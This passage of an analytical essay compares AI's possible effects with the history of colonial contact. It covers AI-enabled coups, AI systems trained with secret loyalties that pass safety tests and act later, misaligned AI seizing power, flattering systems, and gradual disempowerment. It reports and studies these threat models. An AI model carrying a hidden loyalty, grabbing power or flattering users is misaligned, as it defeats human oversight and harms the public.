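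Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in established democracies. A president or general could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to one person instead of the law. The head of an AI company could train systems with a secret loyalty. These systems would pass every safety test and act on that loyalty only after an army had installed them. Or a few insiders could keep the strongest models to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design and political strategy until nobody could stop the group.

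The argument assumes that AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, and that it reliably obeys. Better methods for controlling AI therefore make this danger worse unless they also limit who can give the orders. Replacing soldiers would take many robots and drones, which an army would have to buy over several years and in view of many people. Until then, a plotter would depend on people to run power stations and repair equipment, who could strike as German workers did in 1920. The plotter's opponents might have AI systems too.

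A commenter on the online version of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that someone who seizes power through AI has to trust it completely and can't easily use people to keep it in check. If the systems were misaligned, they could take power for themselves. This ought to deter a careful plotter, but people who attempt coups are often overconfident.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want companies to forbid their AI systems to help with coups and to let outsiders check the systems for secret loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. Rules against helping with coups seem especially valuable, because a military system could refuse illegal orders, as Soviet troops did in 1991, and nobody could bribe or frighten it into obeying. But the rules would have to bind leaders too. Otherwise, a president could have the army's systems retrained to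 obey illegal orders before giving any.

### Governments that no longer need taxpayers

A government could also neglect its people without a coup. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect powerful institutions to lose their reason to invest in people once AI does most of the work. They predict "pyramid replacement", in which companies replace junior staff first and then more senior staff. They warn that full automation would "remove the need for regular people in our economy".

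Competition from AI could remove a selfish ruler's financial incentive to educate children. Suppose a government spends $10,000 on a child's education, which raises the child's lifetime earnings by $60,000. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, the government gets back $18,000, so even a selfish ruler would pay for it. If competition from AI reduces the extra earnings to $20,000, the government gets back only $6,000, and a selfish ruler would rather spend the money on data centres.

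The name comes from the "resource curse", the theory that oil and minerals can be bad for a country's politics because they let rulers fund themselves without taxing their citizens. The evidence is mixed. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over long periods and found in 2011 that growing resource income generally didn't make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that it did have this effect after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries and kept most of the profits. If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect of AI on politics may depend on who receives the income. A state that lived off taxes on a few AI companies would look a lot like an oil state, even if it introduced those taxes to support people who had lost their jobs.

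Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Pensioners are another counterexample. Most do no paid work and cost far more than they pay in tax, but rich democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. People without jobs could protect themselves the same way for as long as elections worked. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and soldiers and officials enforce the results of elections. Nobody knows how well voting would protect people if almost no one was needed as a worker, soldier or official.

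The theory also assumes that AI can take over nearly all work. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), Drago discusses one barrier to this, tacit knowledge, which is the skills that people have but can't easily write down. This barrier could slow automation by years, and in that time voters could change who owns AI and who receives the income from it. They would be wise to do so early, because bad institutions, like the chiefs whom the rubber companies appointed in the Congo, can last long after the reason for them is gone.

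### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Controllers might also be a whole country. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson describes how the country that leads in AI could come to produce almost everything without attacking anyone. Today a country that wants more workers has to wait for children to grow up. With artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people can, it could spend its output on building more workers, who would produce more output. Growth would then get faster as the economy got bigger. Davidson uses the equation

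Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start, t is the number of years and k sets the pace. The table applies the equation to two economies, one of which starts twice as large as the other, with k at 0.01.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 25 | 4.0 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 40 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 45 | 20.0 | 1.8 | 11 |

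If both economies grew by the same percentage every year, the larger would stay twice the size of the smaller. The equation makes the larger economy infinite in year 50, so it can't hold that long, but the gap could become enormous before growth slowed. Most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth nearly this much.

Davidson considers several objections to his own argument. Countries trade, so blocs matter more than single countries, and a bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson says Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and thinks a similar rise could take the American share to about 70 per cent. That is too generous, because the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates show Britain's share only about tripling between 1700 and 1870. If the ratio of American output to everyone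 else's also tripled, from 1:3 to 1:1, the United States would have half of world output, which is right at the threshold.

No country can make everything it needs, either. The most advanced chips, for example, require machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson replies that a leader might accept a few bad months or years in return for lasting dominance.

Davidson thinks a leader could outgrow the rest of the world only through a determined effort to stop technology from spreading. Followers can copy inventions that a leader had to discover, as China did when DeepSeek-R1 reproduced and improved on American training methods. American companies would also have strong reasons to sell their AI abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so AI systems would probably help German engineers build robots in Germany, and the new technology would spread with them.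 A reader of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that leaks and spying would become much rarer once AI systems had replaced the human researchers who know the secrets. That may be true of ideas, but customers could still learn how robots work by taking them apart.

A country could make its lead permanent by using it to claim resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson also thinks it possible, but unlikely, that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. If the company started with $1 trillion of machinery and had nine months before rivals caught up, its machinery would have to double every month to pass the $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. Davidson estimated that machinery would double about once a year just after AGI, and at that rate the company would need more than eight years. He later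 came to think faster doubling more plausible.

### When a lead grows and when it fades

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asks when an early lead in AGI would last. Leaving out limits on hardware, the core of the model is

yearly change in x = a × x + b × z

yearly change in z = c × x + d × z

Here x is the leader's advantage in technology and z is its advantage in putting AI to use. If a and d are negative, each advantage tends to fade as the follower catches up. But using AI provides experience that improves the technology (b), and better technology is easier to put to use (c). When a and d are both negative, the lead keeps growing only if b × c is larger than a × d. For example, if a and d are both −0.2, a × d is 0.04. If b and c are both 0.1, b × c is 0.01 and the lead disappears. If b and c are both 0.9, b × c is 0.81 and the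 lead grows.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with randomly chosen values. Only about a fifth ended in convergence. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62 per cent of the simulations, depending on the length of the head start and how fast investment responded.

These shares are not probabilities, and Sytsma doesn't present them as forecasts. He drew the parameter *a* evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so in five eighths of the simulations a lead in technology reinforced itself by assumption. Those simulations produced 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps. The model therefore shows what would follow if AI sped up its own improvement much more for the leader than for anyone else, but it provides no evidence that this will happen.

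Sytsma's simulations of resistance are more informative. In them, the follower responded once the leader was five times as rich, using a package of measures to restrict the leader's chips and infrastructure. At medium strength, the package prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 per cent of cases where technology did not reinforce itself, but in only 6 per cent where it did. In reality, the follower may not be able to impose such measures. At present, the United States is the leader, and it restricts China's access to chips.

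People in a country that others outgrow could still be richer than before. But by the 1890s, Britain's industrial lead let its armies win battles like Omdurman with very few losses. A hundredfold gap would leave weaker countries dependent on the leader's restraint. The US government, whose country currently leads, is looking forward to a wider gap. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) notes that many poorer countries have been catching up for 25 years and predicts that AI will transform the American economy. Its title borrows historians' name for the period when Europe pulled far ahead of Asia.

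### What controllers would want from other people

Some colonists had a reason to keep local people alive because they needed their labour, but controllers whose AI did all the work would not need other people's labour. They might still want land, water, minerals and electricity, which would make them more like the settlers who wanted local people gone. In most places a data centre needs far less land than a sheep farm, so the conflict might be small at first, but an economy that kept doubling would eventually compete with people for almost everything.

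The people who control AI would also want to be safe from anyone who might overthrow them. Rulers who need workers have to tolerate crowded cities and some education, both of which make revolts easier to organise. They could avoid both if they no longer needed workers.

On the other hand, the controllers would be human, with relatives and friends among everyone else, and many would want admiration or wish other people well. They could also easily afford to be generous. World output is more than $100 trillion a year. If AI multiplied it by ten, paying every person alive $10,000 a year would take less than a tenth of the total. This is probably the best reason to expect that most people would survive and live comfortably under such rulers.

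The low cost of supporting everyone else is a better reason to expect them to survive than to expect them to stay free. In 1876, when many Lakota on the northern Great Plains already lived on government rations, Congress refused to pay for more food until they gave up the Black Hills, where miners had found gold. The food cost the United States very little compared with what it could demand in return. People who lived on payments from those who control AI, and had no work to withhold, could be pressured in the same way.

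### Does AI already repeat colonial extraction?

Some scholars think AI companies already behave like colonisers. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue that companies now treat the details of people's lives as free for the taking, just as colonial powers treated land and minerals. They call this data colonialism. They compare terms of service that nobody reads with the *Requerimiento*, a demand for submission that conquistadors read aloud in Spanish to people who couldn't understand it.

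In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac point to the poorly paid people, many of them in former colonies, who label the data that AI systems learn from. Companies have also tested risky products where the law gave people little protection. For example, the consultancy Cambridge Analytica worked on elections in Kenya and Nigeria before its methods caused a scandal in Britain and the United States. Mohamed and Isaac worked at DeepMind, so the criticism came partly from inside the industry.

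The Indigenous studies scholar Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang had objected to this kind of language years earlier. In *Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor* (2012), they insisted that decolonisation means giving back Indigenous land and life. In their view, applying the word to other good causes makes it easier for settlers to forget the land. Data also differs from land. A company that copies someone's messages leaves the person with the originals, whereas the Cherokee could not go on farming land that settlers had taken. Companies also rarely use violence to make people sign up to their websites.

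Couldry and Mejias reply that they are comparing the scale on which colonialism took resources, not its violence. That is a fair answer but an incomplete one, because it leaves out much of what made colonialism deadly. Most data collection is closer to unforced harm than to coercion, and whether data labelling exploits people depends largely on what other work they can find. The term "colonialism" fits better where officials use AI to police or rank people who have no say, since that is institutional domination in the ordinary sense.

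If Couldry and Mejias are right about what companies want, people have something to bargain with for now, as the Choctaw had deerskins to sell until there were too few deer. Human data and data labelling will protect people only while AI systems need that data and labour.

### Who controls AI in late 2026

A small number of people control some of the strongest AI systems. Anthropic published its plans to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that one special share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. A company owned by the seven founders holds that share. Public shareholders will divide the other 49.9 per cent, however many shares they buy, and Anthropic warned that they generally won't be able to affect the outcome of any vote.

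A trust elects the majority of Anthropic's board. It currently has four trustees, including the former central banker Ben Bernanke, and one empty seat. Lichtenberg adds that the trust's special share carries no right to profits, so in theory the trustees can put safety before money. The founders and trustees, eleven people in total, therefore have nearly all the formal power over the company. The founders' control ends once their holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, while the trust's control has no end date. Extra votes for founders are common at technology companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* names Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Evan Spiegel at Snap as examples.

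The American government can overrule the companies that build AI. In June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their strongest models before release, according to *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026). Compliance is supposed to be voluntary, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that, as of October, the government still hadn't published its rules.

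The government has also begun to choose who may use new models, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Companies previously made that decision themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that industry executives consider it risky to refuse testing, though testing may officially be voluntary.

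American rules also affect foreign laboratories. In November the Commerce Department began to require licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). American companies are also trying to stop distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese developers as under pressure from both the American government and their American rivals. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that their models could end up as much as nine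 months behind. That gap is still small compared with the decades between the Sudanese army's weapons and Britain's.

### What spreads control

Competition between laboratories makes it hard for any one company to dominate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models close to the best available, and customers can switch between them. But all three companies are American, so their rivalry offers little protection against the American government. Chinese laboratories are outside its direct control, but they answer to the Chinese government.

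Open-weight models spread control because anyone can download and run them without the developer's permission. Nobody can withdraw them afterwards, even from criminals. Ramkumar reports that the American guidelines exempt open models released by American companies. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, so chip rules that slow Chinese laboratories also weaken the main source of AI that controllers can't switch off. Even a free model needs a great many chips to do the work of an army or a ministry.

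Courts can restrain both companies and governments. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether American law treats a model's weights as speech, but wants any licensing system to include the protections that speech would get. Courts have less to review when a government avoids making formal rules. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) argues that the June order relies on broad presidential discretion and is meant to avoid the usual ways of holding officials to account. American law also exempts export-control decisions from most ordinary court review. Courts can also be very slow. In 1980, the Supreme Court ruled that the United States owed the Lakota compensation for the Black Hills, which it had taken 103 years earlier.

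Elections can remove a president who abuses control over AI, provided that the army and officials, human or artificial, accept the result. But they don't help people who can't vote in them. About 96 per cent of humanity lives outside the United States, and China doesn't hold competitive national elections, so most people have no vote in either of the two countries that build the strongest AI systems. One of those countries has started to decide who may use these systems.

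## Could AI leave people worse off without any use of force?

Two of the four pathways, disease and unforced harm, need no hostile intent. Most people who carried smallpox and measles to new places didn't mean to, and nobody forced Māori to buy muskets. If AI can do harm in similar ways, preventing coups and building obedient systems won't be enough to protect people.

### AI and engineered pathogens

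Disease was the deadliest consequence of contact in the past. AI carries no germs, but researchers worry that it could help people make dangerous pathogens deliberately. Scientific papers leave out much of the practical knowledge that laboratory work requires, such as how to tell why an experiment failed. An AI system that supplied this knowledge would let more people try to make pathogens, and models that design proteins or whole genomes might help experts make pathogens worse than any found in nature.

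The public evidence is mixed and dated. In 2025 the research group SecureBio and its partners tested AI models on practical problems from virology laboratories. Expert virologists correctly answered about 22 per cent of the questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model got about 44 per cent. The same year, Anthropic tightened the safeguards on a new model because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons.

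But answering questions is easier than doing laboratory work. Active Site, a research organisation, ran a trial that summer in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks like those involved in building a virus. About 5 per cent of those with AI help completed the main tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those with only the internet. Chance could easily explain the difference, and the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Models have improved greatly since then, so the trial is weak evidence that novices would fail today.

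An AI system does not make people ill just by being present, whereas a friendly missionary could bring measles to a village just by arriving. Someone has to decide to make a pathogen, so the danger comes from misuse even if the pathogen then escapes by accident. A deliberate release would belong under coercion.

The comparison with 1492 does hold in one respect, which is that almost everyone would be susceptible to a new pathogen at once, while AI systems can't fall ill. This would matter most if a misaligned system's goals favored removing people, because human attackers would be as vulnerable as their victims unless they had a vaccine.

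### Persuasion and companionship

People may lack immunity, in a looser sense, to machines that flatter, persuade or offer affection. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) write in *Gradual Disempowerment* that societies slowly develop cultural "antibodies" to new technologies, as they did to spam and are still doing to social media. They expect clever propaganda bots and "genuinely enchanting digital romantic partners" to arrive before people have learned to handle them.

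AI can change people's minds. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had about 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 AI models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to about 50 per cent more persuasive, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But the participants had agreed to take part, and a propagandist outside a study first has to get people to listen.

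The evidence on companionship is harder to interpret. In a trial published in 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. The researchers assigned participants to different kinds of conversation but let them choose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

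*Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Anthropic's Claude for cases where the AI might distort a user's beliefs, make value judgements on the user's behalf or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but they became more common over time, and users tended to rate such conversations more highly than others. The higher ratings are the most worrying finding, because a company that trains its models on user ratings could unintentionally make the problem worse.

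The comparison with disease explains the timing of the danger fairly well. When smallpox returned to Iceland in 1707, adults were as susceptible as children. Similarly, today's parents did not grow up with AI companions, so they have little to teach their children about them. But flattery is rarely fatal, people can stop using a chatbot, and a developer can correct a fault for every user within days. If developers keep changing their systems, though, the caution people have learned may soon go out of date, much as immunity to influenza does.

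### Why firms and states may be unable to refuse

A firm may adopt AI even if its managers would rather not. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on human oversight to lose business to companies that don't, because AI will make many decisions faster and more cheaply. Companies can also copy software in moments, while training a skilled worker takes years. Employers have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for AI. And once workers expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to learn it, which makes AI more likely to take it over.

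Suppose having people check every AI decision adds 8 per cent to a firm's costs, in an industry where profits are 5 per cent of costs. A firm that keeps the checks while its rivals drop them will lose money and probably close. If the law requires every firm to keep them, prices rise a little and no firm has to close. States are in a similar position with military AI, except that there is no world government to make them all keep the checks.

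This has the same structure as the musket trade, since adopting is the best choice whatever rivals do. But the result is much less harmful for ordinary firms, because shops that compete by using AI lower prices for their customers, while a tribe's muskets only endangered its neighbours. Governments can also regulate firms. An agreement on the strongest systems would need far fewer parties than one among dozens of Māori tribes, because only a few states and companies build them.

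In other ways AI could be worse than muskets. The Māori arms race slowed once nearly every tribe had guns, partly because a musket bought in 1835 was little better than one bought in 1820. AI keeps improving, so matching a rival this year gives little security next year. Tribes with muskets still decided for themselves when to fight, but an army that hands its decisions to AI to keep up with a rival may lose some control over its own actions, even if it keeps up.

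### Old flaws that AI exposes

On 21 October 2026, governments and companies in Europe and the United States took websites offline because AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Some websites go dark as operators address an AI-detected flaw* that PHP powers roughly 70 per cent of the websites whose programming language is known. An attacker could have used the flaws to take over a web server without a password. Some of the flaws were more than ten years old, according to AP's *Websites struggle after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026).

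OpenAI and its partners had spent two months preparing repairs before the announcement, and AI appears to have found the flaws before any criminals did. This is a good example of AI helping defenders. But OpenAI also said it had found several other significant flaws and expected such findings to "increase sharply".

Repairs can cause trouble too. The US National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network for classified messages on 17 November, and the director of national intelligence blamed the rush to repair PHP. Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration also had failures that month. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report that the government and several of the companies found no evidence that the failures were connected or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft said that AI was not the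 cause in its case. Only the NSA's failure is therefore evidence of the strain of patching.

That strain could grow quickly. If a technical team can repair 50 flaws a month and AI raises the number the team learns about from 40 to 80, its backlog grows by 30 a month and reaches 360 after a year. AI can also help write repairs, but someone still has to install them on old machines that people depend on. Small hospitals and town councils will probably fall behind first, since they have the fewest technical staff.

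Some weaknesses are in the mathematics of encryption. On 2 December, American security agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer encryption. The next day, Geller (2026) reported in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that outside experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

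Two days after that, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their unreleased models had separately led researchers to weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the newer standards, and the companies plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. They are withholding their methods, but secrecy can't protect everyone else for long because, as they note, other laboratories do similar research.

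This is the closest thing to a virgin-soil epidemic that AI has produced so far. The weaknesses had always existed but did no harm until somebody could exploit them, just as Icelanders were susceptible to smallpox before the ship arrived. Unlike smallpox, a software flaw does most of its damage only when someone deliberately exploits it. The defenders also had a warning and a remedy, which the Icelanders did not.

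### Human wages beside AI

People who sell their labour may have to compete with AI that does everything better. Smith (2024), an economics writer, argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that comparative advantage could still keep them in well-paid work. In Smith's example, an AI using a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering for $1,000 of medicine, so the human keeps the job despite being a fifth as productive. Smith adds that patients in a society made rich by AI could easily afford to pay the doctor far more than they do today.

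The argument depends on computing power being scarce. Suppose AI can do a clerk's daily work with one chip and 4 kilowatt-hours of energy, and everything the clerk needs to live takes 20 kilowatt-hours a day to produce. No employer will pay the clerk more than AI would cost for the same work.

| | Chips scarce | Chips plentiful | Chips plentiful, energy scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily rent of a chip | $300 | $0 | $0 |
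| Price of a kilowatt-hour | $0.10 | $0.10 | $1 |
| Highest daily wage for the clerk | $300.40 | $0.40 | $4 |
| Daily cost of the clerk's necessities | $2 | $2 | $20 |

While chips are scarce, the clerk is well paid, because a chip doing clerical work could have earned $300 elsewhere. Once chips are so plentiful that renting one costs almost nothing, the clerk's wage can't exceed the price of 4 kilowatt-hours, which is a fifth of what the clerk needs to survive. A higher energy price doesn't help, because the cost of living rises along with the wage. The clerk may still have a comparative advantage in clerical work, but would starve without land, savings or public support.

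Smith accepts that something like this could happen. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after the motor car arrived, but people had better uses for the land and effort horses needed, and most of the horses disappeared. Smith thinks governments would step in before the same happened to people. Chips may also stay scarce for reasons other than energy, since the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years. When reposting *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, Smith described it as a case for limiting data centres so that AI never takes too much of the energy and land people need.

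Smith also claims that more abundant AI can't make comparative advantage irrelevant, because a richer society will want even more AI. That is true, but it doesn't protect wages. The price of computing power depends on the least valuable task it is still used for, and if chips become plentiful enough, that task may be worth very little.

Critics make the same distinction. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or wages above any particular level. People still keep horses for pleasure, but there are far fewer horses than before. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that people could keep a comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks but earn a fraction of today's pay.

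The economist Pascual Restrepo worked out a long-run version of this future in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). Restrepo assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. AI eventually takes over all the "bottleneck" work, without which growth would stall. People may keep some of the rest because it isn't worth using chips for. Total output then comes close to

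output = A × (Q + s × L)

where Q is the amount of computing power, L is the number of workers, s is the computing power needed to replace one worker, and A is the output of one unit of computing power. Each worker earns A × s, the value of the computing power that would replace them. Suppose there are 100 workers and s is 1. When Q is 100, workers receive half of all income. When Q is 9,900, they receive 1 per cent, though each earns exactly as much as before.

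In this equation wages don't collapse, but workers matter so little to the economy that a general strike would reduce output by only 1 per cent. Whether workers could live on their wages would depend on the prices of food, land and energy, which growing demand from data centres could push up.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) reaches a more hopeful result by treating physical work separately. Moravec's paradox is that machines often struggle with things people find easy, such as walking over rough ground or folding laundry. If some physical tasks still need people, workers keep a lasting share of income even if computing power grows without limit. This result is only as reliable as the forecast that robots will stay worse or more expensive than people at such tasks.

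### Depending on AI

If people stop practising a skill because AI does it better, they lose part of their outside option, like villagers who forget how to weave. There is already some evidence of this in medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four clinics in Poland where AI had begun to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth 28 per cent of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22 per cent of the time afterwards. The study wasn't a controlled trial, and an increase in workload could also explain the fall, but the fall is what one would expect if the doctors had come to rely on AI.

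Skills would be harder to recover if nobody was training new people. Smith imagines that AI takes over medicine for ten years, and then computing power becomes so valuable for other uses that hospitals want human doctors again. By then, many medical schools would have shrunk or closed.

People can depend on a system without losing control of it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the goals, the rules and who is in charge. It calls disempowerment permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic way to get it back. A hospital that relies on AI to read scans can still switch suppliers or retrain its doctors. The danger grows if it can't do either in the time patients can wait. When a network failure stopped flights across the United States on 13 November 2026, they took more than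 four hours to resume, and airlines cancelled many of them.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition, falling wages and dependence could together cause humanity to lose control of its future, even if no AI system tries to take it. They start from the claim that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because economies need workers and governments need officials and soldiers.

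If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken. In the United States, wages make up about 60 per cent of national income and consumer spending about 70 per cent. People can influence what the economy produces because they have money to spend, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. AI may also be better than people at pursuing whatever an institution already rewards, including things that harm people, such as addictive entertainment.

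Trouble in one area then spreads to the others. A company that has replaced its workers can use its profits to lobby against rules that would protect them. Attempts to fix one problem may move it elsewhere. Taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, for example, would leave people dependent on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that if all these institutions drift away from human interests together, people could become unable to influence what happens or, in the worst case, to feed themselves.

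They compare a milder outcome with the position of Indigenous cultures in North America today. Artists there have better tools and wider audiences than their ancestors did, yet their nations have little influence over the countries around them. The comparison is a good description of how people could be comfortable and creative but powerless, but it leaves out that those nations lost their influence largely through war, removal and imposed laws. The history of contact therefore offers no clear case of a people who lost control of their future only because others no longer needed their work.

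### Would everyone lose influence, or only most people?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, doubts that the process would disempower everyone. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson points out that even if wages disappeared, humans would by default still own the companies, chips and land. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it. If the systems were aligned, the leaders of powerful states and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were losing control. These leaders are few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that a world where aligned AI leaves all humans powerless is about a tenth as likely as one where a few people hold extreme power or misaligned AI causes a catastrophe.

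This is a strong reply to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it gives little reassurance to most people, who own very few of the assets that AI would make valuable. Davidson accepts that economic change could concentrate power among a few people even if nobody tried to seize it.

Ownership also protects people only while the law protects their property. In the early 1920s, the Osage of Oklahoma were among the richest people in the world per head, because they owned the rights to the oil under their reservation. Congress let local courts put many of them under financial guardians, who were usually white and often stole from them. Several Osage were murdered for their shares of the oil money. People who lived on income from AI companies would have more political power than the Osage had, at least at first, but they would need to hold on to it to protect their income.

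Davidson also tries to build the strongest case for a world in which everyone loses influence, though he still finds it less likely than one where a few people keep their power. In this scenario, about twenty AI companies in rival countries sell systems that don't seek power but are slightly misaligned. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down the long-term risks. Some people insist on truthful AI and worry about where things are heading. They start fewer companies and use AI less, so their share of the world's wealth shrinks. This doesn't require AI to disobey its makers, since a developer may want its chatbot to flatter customers.

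In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) makes the different objection that such scenarios leave out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which one change reinforces another but few in which people notice and push back. In Jedlička's view, the mere expectation of powerful AI could set off strikes, new political movements and serious conflict long before AI could replace most workers. The outcome would then depend on who won those conflicts as well as on what the technology could do.

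The history of contact supports part of this objection. The Yir Yoront didn't passively lose their beliefs when steel axes arrived, although an anthropologist had predicted they would, and Māori protests in the 1970s helped revive a treaty that a chief justice had once dismissed. But resistance can fail, and *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that strikes and protests work less well once employers and governments no longer need the people who take part.

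Davidson expects people to have time to respond, because a gradual process would be visible as it happened. They might well see it, but recognising a problem hasn't always helped in the past. Choctaw chiefs complained about the rum trade in 1772, while they still had deerskins to sell and land to bargain with, and the trade continued. Workers, voters and soldiers still have a great deal to withhold, but they will have much less to bargain with if they wait for clear proof that AI has made them unnecessary.
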